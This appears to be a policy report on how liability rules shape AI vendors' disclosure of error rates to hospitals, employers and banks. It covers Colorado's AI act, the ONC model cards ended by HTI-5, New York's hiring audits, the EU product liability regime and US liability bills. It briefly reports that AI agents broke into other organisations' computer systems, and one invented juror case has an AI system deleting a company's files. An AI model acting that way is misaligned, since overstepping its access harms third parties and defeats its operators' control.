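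|---|---|---|
| Developer's duty of care | Reasonable care against known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination | None |
| Reports to the attorney general | Known or reasonably foreseeable risks of discrimination | None |
| Impact assessments and risk management | Required | Not required |
| Fault in discrimination lawsuits | No special rule | Divided by share of blame |
| Indemnities | No special rule | Void for a firm's own discrimination |

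The 2026 act drops the words "reasonably foreseeable", a change that matters most for testing. Under the 2024 act, a vendor that never checked for age bias could have breached its duty of care, because the risk was easy to foresee. Under the 2026 act, the vendor has to disclose only what it knows. Colorado's new rules on fault may restore some of the pressure to test, since a court could find a vendor at fault for not testing, but only if somebody sues and can show the bias.

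The earlier act drew heavy criticism from industry, and Elon Musk's company xAI challenged it in federal court. The US Justice Department joined the case in April 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, the attorney general agreed to delay enforcement, and the court's order also covers any replacement passed in the same session. The order bars enforcement for violations up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction, which the company had until 11 June to file. If the court still hasn't ruled in January, the attorney general won't be able to enforce the disclosure duties at first. The order doesn't stop applicants from suing under existing discrimination law, so the rules on fault could have an effect sooner.

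The attorney general published draft rules on 11 August and invited comments until at least 26 October. By 1 January 2027, the act requires final rules on the notices deployers give people who receive an unfavourable decision, and on those people's rights to correction and human review. It doesn't require rules on the documents that vendors give deployers. The act's start date, also 1 January, doesn't depend on the attorney general finishing the rules, although Davis Polk describes it as conditional on that.

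### California and New York

Two other state laws require the largest AI developers to disclose safety information, but not specifically to deployers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish safety frameworks and to report serious incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires them to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). Both laws concern catastrophic risks, so developers need not include in their frameworks how often a model gives bad medical advice.

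## Evidence from hospitals, employers and banks

Where no law requires developers to disclose ordinary error rates, deployers that pay for the errors have to get the figures some other way, as hospitals, employers and banks have all tried to do. US hospitals are the most useful case. From 2025, a federal rule required vendors of medical records software to supply safety information about predictive tools. Another rule ends that requirement on 28 December 2026, but hospitals will still be liable for how they use the tools.

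### What a hospital must do about biased software

Section 1557 of the US Affordable Care Act bans discrimination by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programmes that receive federal money. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained how the ban applies to clinical algorithms in 45 CFR 92.210, the rule behind Luan and colleagues' model of physician liability. The rule covers anything that supports a clinical decision, from an AI model to a paper triage flowchart.

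Under the regulation, a hospital must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure a protected characteristic, and to reduce the risk that its use of each one leads to discrimination, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care* (2024). The triage assistant asks for the patient's age, so the hospital group would have to identify it as such a tool. If the group knew that the assistant misjudged children six times as often as it misjudged adults, HHS might expect the group to reduce that risk, for example by having nurses check the advice.

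The regulation requires much less of a hospital that doesn't know of a problem. HHS does not require hospitals to obtain a tool's training data, but a hospital with reason to suspect a problem should consult public sources or the developer. If someone complains, HHS may consider the hospital's size, whether it used the tool as the developer intended, whether it has a process for evaluating tools, and whether the developer had given it information about variables that could lead to discrimination. A document showing the children's error rate would therefore help the group comply, but it would also make inaction harder to excuse, so a hospital that cared only about penalties might prefer not to ask for it.

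Looking at a tool's inputs can also miss the worst problems. The California Department of Justice (2026) cites a 2019 study in *Science* of an algorithm that chose patients for extra care. The algorithm used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for medical need. Black patients had less access to care and so cost less, which made them look healthier than they were. Removing race from the inputs doesn't fix this. To find the problem, a hospital would have to know what the algorithm was predicting, and preferably its results for each group.

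It is unclear how strictly HHS will enforce the regulation. Hospitals had to comply by 1 May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reported that HHS had reorganised and removed several compliance guides from its website. In October 2025 a federal court struck down parts of the wider rule that concerned gender identity. A Federal Register notice (2026) listing those parts does not include 92.210. Hospitals remain exposed to malpractice claims whatever HHS does.

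### The 31 facts vendors had to supply

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of HHS, certifies medical records software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of US hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). From the start of 2025, ONC's HTI-1 rule required vendors that included a predictive tool in certified software, such as a sepsis alert, to manage the tool's risks and give users 31 facts about it. ONC called these facts "source attributes", and most people called the full set a model card.

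HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) explains that users had to be able to find the facts, in plain language, within the software. The table compares the cards with the six things a hospital paying for the triage assistant's errors would want to know.

| What the hospital wants to know | What the card offered |
|---|---|
| Error rates, separately for children and other groups | Measures of accuracy and fairness, but not necessarily for children |
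| Known ways of failing | Known risks, limits and unsuitable uses |
| Behaviour under the hospital's own settings | Nothing from the vendor, though the hospital could add its own findings |
| Notice before the model changes | A schedule for maintenance and updates |
| Incidents at other hospitals | Nothing |
| Advice on monitoring | How the vendor would monitor and maintain the tool |

The cards still matched the hospital's list more closely than large AI developers' system cards do. The rule let a vendor report that it had no information on certain facts, including validation by outsiders, but the vendor had to disclose this on the card. A hospital comparing two sepsis alerts could see that nobody outside the company had tested one of them.

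ONC's *Decision support interventions* states that the vendor also had to provide the facts about any predictive tool it supplied as part of a certified product, even if another company had developed the tool. A records vendor that wanted to sell the triage assistant inside its software would have had to get the facts from the assistant's developer. A hospital that bought the same assistant separately, from a firm outside the certification programme, had no right to a card.

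HHS meant the two rules to work together. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) told clinicians that the information could help them comply with the nondiscrimination rule and urged them to ask their managers and vendors to "show me the source attributes!"

### Why ONC ended the duty

ONC proposed dropping the cards in December 2025, less than a year after they became compulsory. It gave its reasons in the Federal Register:

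1. Vendors reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the cards. ONC knew of no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had opened one.
2. The benefits had not appeared. ONC had once estimated that better-informed choices of sepsis software alone could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it had found no research showing that the cards had improved hospitals' decisions.
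3. The duty was uneven. Vendors of certified software had to comply, while technology companies selling similar tools outside the programme did not, and ONC lacked the power to regulate them all.
4. Vendors complained that the duty was costly and discouraged innovation. President Trump had also revoked the executive orders on AI that ONC cited when it adopted the cards, and had ordered agencies to remove obstacles to American AI.

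The final rule, HTI-5, came out in October 2026. *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that ONC removed only 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria, after proposing to remove 34. But ONC went ahead with ending the cards and the duty to manage risks. *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (The Nonalgorithmic, 2026) gives another reason from the final rule, that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the nondiscrimination rule.

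The EHR Association (2026), which represents the records vendors, welcomed the final rule in general terms. It had complained to ONC in 2025 about the burden of the cards. Most public comments on the cards opposed removing them, according to Nonalgorithmic, a blog on medicine and AI.

The savings from ending the cards are hard to compare with the loss. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) reports HHS's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings, or about $108 million a year, but that covers every change in HTI-5, so the share from ending the cards must be smaller. In the triage example, knowing the children's error rate was worth $300,000 a year to one hospital group. If the cards gave 360 groups information of that value, they would be worth as much as the entire rule saves. Because the triage figures are invented, this shows only that the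 cards would have paid for themselves if they helped a modest number of large buyers. ONC objects that nobody has shown they helped any buyers.

Relying on the FDA leaves gaps. Many tools in medical records software fall outside its review. *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI*, an opinion article in The Regulatory Review by the founder of a company called Precoh, cites an analysis that found most public summaries of cleared AI devices lacked details such as sample sizes and the mix of patients. The nondiscrimination rule is also an incomplete substitute, because it requires hospitals to look for bias but doesn't require vendors to answer their questions.

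### Whether anyone read the cards

No one has published how often users opened the cards, so ONC's statement that it had no public evidence of anyone reading them is only weak evidence that they went unread. Vendors could have counted this in their own software, but the rule gave them no reason to publish the result, and the cards had been available for only a year.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, disputed ONC's account. His office began an inquiry into hospitals' use of algorithms in August 2022, before either federal rule existed. Many of the hospitals it questioned said they relied on vendors' assurances that their tools were unbiased. They also said they knew little about how vendors built their models because the vendors treated that information as proprietary. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias.

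These hospitals were already liable for malpractice and subject to Section 1557, and they still hadn't obtained the information. This is some of the best available evidence that deployer liability isn't enough by itself. But the letter doesn't say how many hospitals the inquiry covered, and a hospital answering an attorney general has an obvious reason to blame its vendor.

Bonta also cited the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. About 90% of the more than 150 members who answered its survey in 2025 rated transparency about AI as important, and 36 health systems were using the coalition's model card. The survey measured what members wanted rather than what they read. Organisations that join the coalition also probably care more about transparency than most.

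Several critics of HTI-5 argue that ONC considered the wrong readers. The Regulatory Review article says the cards were for the staff who buy software, check compliance and monitor quality. If so, the number of clinicians who open a card is a poor measure of its value. Suppose one manager at the hospital group had read a card once, seen the error rate for children, and hired nurses to check the advice. Twelve fewer children would be injured each year, but the access log would show only one visit.

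ONC would have a stronger case if purchasing teams ignored the cards too. Nobody seems to have published evidence on this either way.

### What hospitals can ask for instead

Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to require the 31 facts as a term of the purchase agreement and again at every update, and to keep their own records of alerts that staff override. It isn't yet known how many vendors will agree to these terms. A promise to supply documents also wouldn't change the standard clauses that limit what a vendor pays when a tool fails.

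The compulsory card probably mattered most to small buyers. Suppose negotiating for the facts costs $20,000 in lawyers' and specialists' time. The hospital group gains $300,000 a year from knowing the children's error rate, so it should pay. A clinic with 5,000 consultations a year, a fifth of them about children, would gain only $15,000. Asking would lose it money, at least in the first year, and a vendor might ignore the request. Under HTI-1, the clinic got the same card as the hospital group for free.

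ONC predicts in its final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that lower barriers to certification will bring in more vendors and give hospitals more choice. More choice would give hospitals more bargaining power if they could tell the products apart. Without comparable information, they may choose by price.

In June 2026, HHS officials said the health sector's main requests included support with governance and with evaluating AI tools (Olsen, 2026, *HHS details takeaways from sweeping AI request for information*).

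A powerful buyer can also learn a lot by checking a vendor's work. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, is testing AI to decide whether to approve treatments in advance. In the first three months, it sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors over problems that included late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials. Nonalgorithmic reports that in Texas the AI approved 62% of requests, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. Medicare could calculate this 22-point gap without seeing inside any model, though it isn't an error rate, since some of those requests may have needed a human decision anyway. The public learned of the gap only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a campaign group, sued for the records.

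### What the end of the cards could reveal

HTI-5 removes a vendor's duty to inform but leaves the hospital liable. If hospitals' liability creates enough demand for safety information, vendors should keep supplying it. If they stop, the legal duty was probably the main reason they disclosed it.

Because disclosure might be changing across the whole industry, researchers could compare tools in certified software with similar tools that HTI-1 never covered. Suppose the share of covered tools with published accuracy figures fell from 80% to 50% over two years, while the share among the other tools fell from 30% to 25%. Ending the duty would then account for roughly 25 points of the 30-point drop among covered tools, since the other tools also dropped 5 points. Splitting the results by hospital size would show whether large hospitals kept their information while small ones lost it.

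It is too early to draw conclusions, because the duty runs until 28 December. Even next year's results may be misleading. Vendors have already built the cards, and leaving an old one in place takes almost no effort, so a decline in disclosure may first appear as cards that nobody updates. Hospitals may also get the information privately, where researchers can't count it. And if HHS rarely enforces 92.210, a fall in disclosure might show only that weak liability creates little demand for it. For a baseline, researchers would need to save copies of the current cards before vendors take them down.

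### New York employers and the missing audits

Unlike HTI-1, New York City's Local Law 144 puts the duty on the deployer. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to screen applicants unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants about the tool. The law does not require the vendor to help the employer comply.

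The audit compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. If it selects 75 of 300 men and 40 of 200 women, the rates are 25% and 20%, and the women's "impact ratio" is 20 divided by 25, or 0.8. The audit has no minimum passing ratio, so an employer can publish a low ratio and keep using the tool, although rejected applicants could then use the figure in a lawsuit. The law doesn't require a comparison by age or disability.

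*Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers may still have complied, because the law covers a tool only if it largely replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, thinks its tool falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Hospitals have the same difficulty when a developer discloses nothing.

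Groves, Metcalf, Kennedy and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, interviewed 16 people working under the law and found that auditors had trouble getting the data they needed. The records may be split between the employer and the vendor, and applicants often don't state their race. City rules let several employers pool their data in one audit, which suits a vendor with many customers. But a pooled result may hide a problem at one employer, much as an average error rate hides the results for children in the triage example.

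The first violation carries a fine of up to $500, and each later one up to $1,500. Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so a year of unaudited use could cost more than $500,000. The city has seldom enforced these penalties. The New York State Comptroller reported in December 2025 that the responsible city agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

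Employers had little to fear under Local Law 144 if they skipped the audit, but publishing a bad one carried some risk. Because they faced so little pressure to comply, they had little reason to press their vendors. The law is poor evidence of what serious deployer liability would achieve, because employers have faced hardly any liability under it.

### When applicants sue the vendor

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, tests whether job applicants can hold a hiring software vendor liable. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday but not the employers. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them.

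Employment discrimination law mainly covers employers, so Workday argued that it was the wrong defendant. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency, but she let the case continue on the theory that it had acted as an agent of employers who had allegedly given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. In May 2025 she let Mobley pursue his age discrimination claim on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over, though this ruling was preliminary and Workday could later ask her to reverse it. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

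The case has already forced Workday to disclose information that an employer would struggle to get. In July 2025 Lin ordered the company to identify the customers that had enabled certain AI features from HiredScore, a company it had bought. According to Workday's own filings, 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its software during the period. One employer sees only its own applicants and may have too few in any group to find a pattern, while the vendor can look across thousands of employers.

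The information the parties exchange may stay confidential, and it comes years after employers chose the software. Private cases like this one have mattered more since 2025, when the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission stopped pursuing complaints based only on a practice's unequal effects.

### Banks that must validate what they buy

US bank supervisors have long treated a faulty model as a danger to the bank that uses it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued guidance on model risk, telling banks to validate the models they use, including those they buy. Validation meant examining whether the design made sense, monitoring the model in use, and comparing its predictions with what happened.

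The guidance listed what a bank should expect from a vendor, including evidence of how the vendor developed the model, test results, and an account of the model's limitations and of where its use could cause problems. It allowed for vendors keeping some details secret, in which case the bank should rely more on its own tests, such as changing the inputs to see how the results move or comparing the model with another one. The bank should also have a plan in case the vendor withdrew the model.

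In April 2026 the federal bank regulators replaced their guidance on models with a shorter version aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It still covers purchased models but leaves out generative AI. A bank that buys an ordinary credit-scoring model therefore has clearer guidance than one that buys an assistant built on a language model.

Banks can also check a model more easily than hospitals can. Suppose a vendor predicts that 4% of a bank's borrowers will default and the true rate is 5%. Among 10,000 loans, the bank would expect 400 defaults and see about 500, a gap far too large to be chance. The hospital group's assistant makes about four serious errors in 10,000 consultations, and reviewers have to look for them. But a bank never learns whether the people it turned down would have repaid, so default records are a poor guide to whether a model treats applicants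 fairly. Employers have the same problem with the candidates they reject.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that turns someone down must give specific reasons if asked, and can't use the complexity of its model as an excuse. A scoring model that produced no reasons would be almost useless to a lender, so vendors supply short reason codes with each credit score, such as a high balance on existing cards. These codes explain individual decisions and don't reveal the model's error rate or bias, but they show that vendors will build disclosure into a product if customers can't lawfully use it otherwise.

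There is little evidence of what vendors give banks in practice, because banks' validation files are confidential. The US Treasury's *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector* (2024), which drew on 42 interviews, recommended a "nutrition label" for AI products that would state what data the vendor had used in training and where it came from. This recommendation suggests that vendors were not already giving banks that information.

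Small lenders are in a weaker position. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, reported in 2025 that the credit union regulator had only limited guidance on model risk and no power to examine credit unions' technology suppliers. Bank regulators can examine many of the suppliers that banks use.

### When liable deployers get information

| | Hospitals | Employers in New York | Banks |
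|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer power | Large groups can negotiate, clinics can't | Weak for most, as the vendor holds the pooled data | Strong for large banks, weak for small lenders |
| Repeated dealing | Long relationships, but serious errors are rare and switching is costly | Yearly audits, but no news of how rejected applicants would have done | Continual monitoring, with frequent and measurable defaults |
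| Expert regulator | ONC, which is withdrawing from the subject | A consumer agency that relies on complaints | Supervisors who examine banks' models and many of their suppliers |
| Enforcement | Uncertain under 92.210, with malpractice claims as well | Rare, apart from private lawsuits | Regular examinations |

Banks appear to be the best placed of the three to get documentation from AI vendors, probably more because of bank examiners than because of liability to customers. An examiner can ask to see the validation of a purchased model before anyone has been harmed, so a bank has reason to make the vendor's documents a condition of buying. A hospital's need for the same documents usually becomes urgent only after an injury, long after it has signed the contract.

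Buyer power may achieve less than it seems without such a check. Many New York employers are far larger than the firms that sell them hiring software, but their size does little to increase disclosure if they don't want to know whether the software is biased. The nondiscrimination rule could similarly discourage hospitals from asking about problems, because a hospital that receives a warning has to act on it.

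Dealing with the same vendor repeatedly helps a buyer only if the buyer can see how the product performed. A bank that finds too many defaults can confront the vendor with the bank's own figures and threaten not to renew. A hospital may use the same records software for a decade and still recognise too few errors to make a case, so a vendor's test results are more useful to it than to a bank.

These comparisons can't isolate a single cause, because banks and hospitals differ in their data, staff, regulators and the harm they can do. Small banks and credit unions of similar size that buy the same scoring model would make a closer comparison. If the banks received fuller documents, bank regulators' power to examine vendors would be a likely explanation. If they didn't, size probably matters more, and a standard card for every buyer would help small lenders and clinics more than greater liability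 would.

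## Other ways to divide liability, and what each does to disclosure

No examiner can demand a developer's test results on a hospital's behalf, so disclosure depends largely on whether the developer gains by testing its model and sharing the results. Leaving the loss with the deployer gives the developer little reason to do either. Lawmakers could instead make the developer pay, divide the loss according to fault, or free the developer from liability if it discloses the risks.

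### Strict liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which extends strict liability to the makers of defective software and components, applies to products released from 9 December 2026. Companies that are liable for the same damage can be held jointly liable, as Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*

If the triage assistant misjudged a child's condition because of a fault in the model, the family could sue the model's developer as well as the application vendor. The family would still have to prove a defect, and an overall rate of 4 serious errors in 10,000 consultations might not count as one, since nurses also make mistakes.

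The Directive makes proof easier. Once the family has presented enough evidence to make its claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. If the developer withholds it, the court presumes the product was defective unless the developer shows otherwise.

Under these rules, a developer has little to gain from hiding a bad test result. Suppose it has measured 12 serious errors in 10,000 consultations about children. If it hands over the report, the family can use it as evidence, and if it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

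A developer that never ran the test has no results to withhold. Running it would cost about $660,000, which no family would spend on a $50,000 claim. The Directive also gives families some help here, because it lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the family shows that a defect is likely. Courts have not yet decided how much evidence a family needs to show this in an AI case.

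### What a liable developer gains by telling hospitals

If the law went further and made the developer pay for every serious triage error, the developer would do the safety work and would also have a reason to test the model on children. Having nurses check children's consultations would save it a net $300,000 a year per hospital group, or $15 million across fifty groups, far more than the test would cost.

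The developer would have to pay for the nurses and tell the hospitals about the rate. But the disclosure would not lower the developer's price the way it does under deployer liability, because the hospitals would no longer bear the loss.

This reasoning assumes that injured patients receive compensation. If only half of them do, the nurses' checks save the developer $300,000, which is what the checks cost. If publishing the rate then led even one more family to sue, the developer would spend less by keeping it private. So a law that makes developers liable may do little to increase disclosure if most injured patients never claim.

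### Proposals in the US Congress

No US state had enacted strict liability for AI products when Nguyen and colleagues were writing. In autumn 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computer systems, members of Congress proposed new rules on who should be responsible for such agents.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October. It would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A Taiwanese news report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, lists the main provisions. An operator that knew its agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking would face civil and criminal liability. So would a developer that lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. Federal and state attorneys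 general could bring cases against either.

The "should have known" standard would make it risky for a developer to avoid testing. Withholding results would do little to protect it, because leading developers already publish results on their models' hacking abilities. A developer's best defence would be evidence that its safeguards were reasonable, which gives it a reason to test them and keep records. But the bill covers only hacking, so it might apply if a hospital's AI agent broke into another hospital's patient records, but not if the triage assistant misjudged a fever.

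Democratic Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October. The draft would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm, according to Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*. A patient who bought nothing from the developer is one such third party.

As Ramakrishnan argues, making lawsuits easier could discourage testing. But if a developer has to pay no matter how careful it was, it also saves money by finding faults it can fix.

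An older bill, the AI LEAD Act, would cover ordinary medical errors. Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025 to classify AI systems as products. In *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims* (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, 2025), Hawley compared AI systems to a defective toy car, whose maker parents can sue. According to Stone's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*, patients could sue developers for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty, or under strict liability. A deployer could be liable for altering or misusing the system, but could ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer was solvent and available to be sued. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* adds that foreign developers would have to appoint a US agent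 to receive lawsuits, so more of them could be sued.

In *Durbin, Hawley Join to Introduce Products Liability Cause of Action Bill*, the health care law firm Hooper Lundy expects the bill to push developers towards more transparency. Claims for failure to warn would have that effect, but claims for breach of warranty could discourage developers from publishing error rates that might prove too low. If hospitals could usually get out of lawsuits, they might also ask developers fewer questions.

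Contracts could undo any of these laws by making the customer reimburse the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Products Liability Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures, would void business contracts that shift a leading developer's liability onto others, according to the institute's summary. In the earlier example, OpenAI would then have to pay its $1.4 million share itself.

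### Dividing the loss by fault

Under relative fault, a court divides damages according to each party's share of the blame, as Colorado will require in discrimination lawsuits over AI decisions. Each party's share of the damages can then be too small to justify a precaution that would be worthwhile overall.

A developer that bears a fixed share of the losses saves that share of the $1.0 million in losses that the safety work prevents. The work costs $600,000, so the developer comes out ahead only if its share is more than 60%. At 40%, it saves $400,000 and ends up $200,000 worse off. The hospital group saves the other $600,000 and could cover the developer's shortfall by paying a higher price, but only if it can see that the model has improved.

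In practice a developer's share may fall if it takes more care. If a court would assign it a share *a* of the losses without the safety work and *b* with it, the work pays for itself when

*a* × $2.0 million − *b* × $1.0 million > $600,000.

A developer that would bear 40% of the liability without the safety work and 10% with it saves $700,000 by doing the work, so it does it. If careful developers owed nothing, a share of just over 30% for careless ones would be enough to induce the work. But the court has to be able to tell careful developers from careless ones, which gives a developer a reason to document its safety work for a future judge, though not necessarily to show the documents to hospitals.

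Relative fault gives the developer less incentive to disclose the model's error rate on children. Suppose courts would assign 30% of the fault to a developer that never tested the model on children, 70% to one caught hiding a bad result, and 20% to one that told the hospitals about it. As before, a hidden report has a one in four chance of being discovered.

1. A developer that doesn't test pays 30% of $2.0 million, or $600,000.
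2. A developer that hides the result pays $1.4 million if the report comes out and $600,000 otherwise, an average of $800,000.
3. A developer that tells the hospitals pays less in damages. Nurses check the children's consultations, the losses fall to $1.4 million, and its 20% share is $280,000. But its price falls by $720,000, so telling costs it $1.0 million.

The price falls because the hospital group now expects higher costs. Without information about the model, the group expected to pay 70% of an average loss of $1.0 million, or $700,000. It now expects to pay 80% of $1.4 million, plus $300,000 for the nurses, for a total of $1.42 million.

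The developer therefore does best by not testing. Hiding a result costs more than disclosing it only if the result is more likely than not to come out. For not testing to cost more than disclosing, courts would have to put over 70% of the fault on developers that skipped the test.

Relative fault also creates a problem when one party cannot pay. If the hospital group were insolvent, patients would lose its share of the damages unless the developer was jointly liable. With joint liability, the developer would save the full $1.0 million by doing the safety work.

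### How mock jurors assign fault

In the United States, a jury often decides each party's share of liability. To study how people might do this in AI cases, Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online to act as jurors. Each judged two of four invented cases: someone used AI in a fake kidnapping scam, a friend passed on a harmful AI-written weight-loss plan, a confidential manuscript leaked, or an AI system deleted a company's files.

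The experiment had three stages:

1. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the company supplying the AI system, the person using it and the AI system itself.
2. The researchers told them that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again without it.
3. Participants learned legal rules that turn fault into compensation. They divided the fault a third time while a calculator showed how much each party would pay.

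Among participants who passed the attention checks, 36% put some blame on the AI system in at least one case. In 71 (73%) of the 97 judgments assigning blame to the AI system, some of that blame went to the victim, the user or both in the second stage.

One participant first assigned 40% of the fault to the company, 35% to the user, 15% to the AI system and 10% to the victim. The participant then gave the AI system no share and assigned 30% to the company, 45% to the user and 25% to the victim. For a $50,000 injury, the company would owe $15,000 under the second division. It would owe $27,500 if it had kept its original 40% and taken on the AI system's 15%.

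The 73% figure depends on the assumption that the company should take on all of the AI system's blame. If participants had divided that blame among the other parties in proportion to their existing shares, some would have gone to users and victims anyway. The victim or user received more than this proportional share in 26 of 95 judgments, or 27%. The 27% figure is the better measure for anyone who does not already think the company should answer for everything its system does.

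The third stage tested whether participants would adjust their findings to get a preferred result. Some US states give victims nothing if they are at least 50% at fault. Participants rarely moved a share across such a threshold, doing so in 10 of 258 judgments after learning about a rule with one, compared with 3 of 131 after learning only rules without thresholds. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49% while giving almost the same explanation as before.

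Nguyen and colleagues propose joint liability for companies and users that carelessly supply or use generative AI. This would protect victims when the user cannot pay, but not when jurors shift the blame to the victim.

The study did not test how jurors would divide fault between a developer and a hospital. It treated the supplier as one company, on the grounds that a developer and a deployer can settle their shares by contract. In the triage example, the study's user corresponds most closely to a nurse or hospital. If real juries also moved blame from the AI system to its users, a developer's share could fall further below the 60% it needs to justify the safety work. But real jurors hear from lawyers and deliberate together, which these participants did not do. The study also didn't vary the supplier's disclosures, so it gives no evidence on whether publishing an error rate would reduce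 a supplier's share.

### Immunity in return for disclosure

The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, would make developers that publish certain documents immune from civil lawsuits over their AI products' errors when a "learned professional" used the product to serve a client. The bill defines a learned professional as a licensed individual, such as a doctor or lawyer, who owes clients a duty of care and exercises independent judgment.

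The definition of "developer" includes anyone who trains or modifies an AI product, controls its design or sells it under their own brand. The application vendor could therefore qualify, not just the company that trained the model. A hospital that modified the assistant might also claim to be a developer.

The immunity would depend on how the hospital used the assistant. A licensed nurse who reviewed its advice before passing it on would probably count as a learned professional. If patients received the advice with no clinician involved, the developer would have no immunity.

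| Part of the bill | What it provides |
|---|---|
| Model card | Public before release, covering data sources, test methods, performance, intended uses, limitations and safeguards, at least as rigorously as industry peers |
| Model specification | Public before release, including hidden instructions to the model, guiding documents used in training and instructions to human raters |
| Guidance for professionals | Clear documentation of known limitations, ways of failing and suitable uses |
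| Redactions | Allowed in the specification only for trade secrets unrelated to safety, each with a written justification |
| Updates | Due within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering a new and material way of failing |
| Conduct without immunity | Recklessness and wilful misconduct |
| State claims left in place | Fraud, knowing misrepresentation, and conduct outside professional use |

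Hospitals would learn much more from the model specification than most can now about how a developer wants its model to behave. The card would have to include performance measures, but the bill doesn't require separate figures for triage or for children. A developer only has to be as rigorous as its peers, so if no competitor tests on children, it doesn't have to either.

The update rule is also weaker than it looks. A developer that discovered the children's error rate would have 30 days to publish it. At 24 injured children a year, the model would injure about two more in that time, and the developer would remain immune. A developer that missed the deadline would lose its immunity only if the delay caused a later injury, so a family would have to show that the nurse would have acted differently after reading the update. The 30 days begin only when the developer discovers the problem, so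 a developer would face fewer deadlines if it didn't look for problems.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025, and the Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee. Its proposed start date, 1 December 2025, has passed. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

### The case for the RISE Act and the case against

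Supporters of the bill argue that developers now face legal risk even when trained professionals use their products responsibly, and that differing state laws discourage investment. The Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) describes the bill as letting professionals make informed choices while keeping them responsible for their advice. It denies that the bill grants blanket immunity, since developers must disclose to receive protection. The bill's findings add that better information would help courts divide responsibility when errors occur.

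The economic theory partly supports this case. Deployer liability works best when deployers can see the risk, and the RISE Act would require developers to disclose part of it to them. The Act's immunity would also give developers one less reason to withhold information, since they would have less to fear from a patient's lawyer reading their model cards.

One objection is that professionals could know about a risk and still be unable to reduce it. Suppose the developer accurately publishes the error rate for children and meets every other condition. Even if nurses check the children's consultations, 12 children and 16 adults a year still suffer injuries. The group bears their $1.4 million in losses and pays $300,000 for the checks, while the developer owes nothing.

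The nurses cannot retrain the model. If the developer spent $600,000 to halve the error rate, the group's costs would fall from $1.7 million to $1.0 million, so the group would pay up to $700,000 more for the improved model. The developer would have to collect at least $600,000 of that, or 86%, to break even, and the group could prevent that by bargaining hard. If the developer were liable and paid for the checks, it would save the whole $700,000.

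The group could switch to a safer model, and public error rates would help it choose one. An individual nurse may not have that choice, because the hospital decides which software to use. Checks also wouldn't help with errors that look plausible to an experienced nurse. If the developer discloses such a risk, she has a reason to avoid the tool but still doesn't know how to use it safely.

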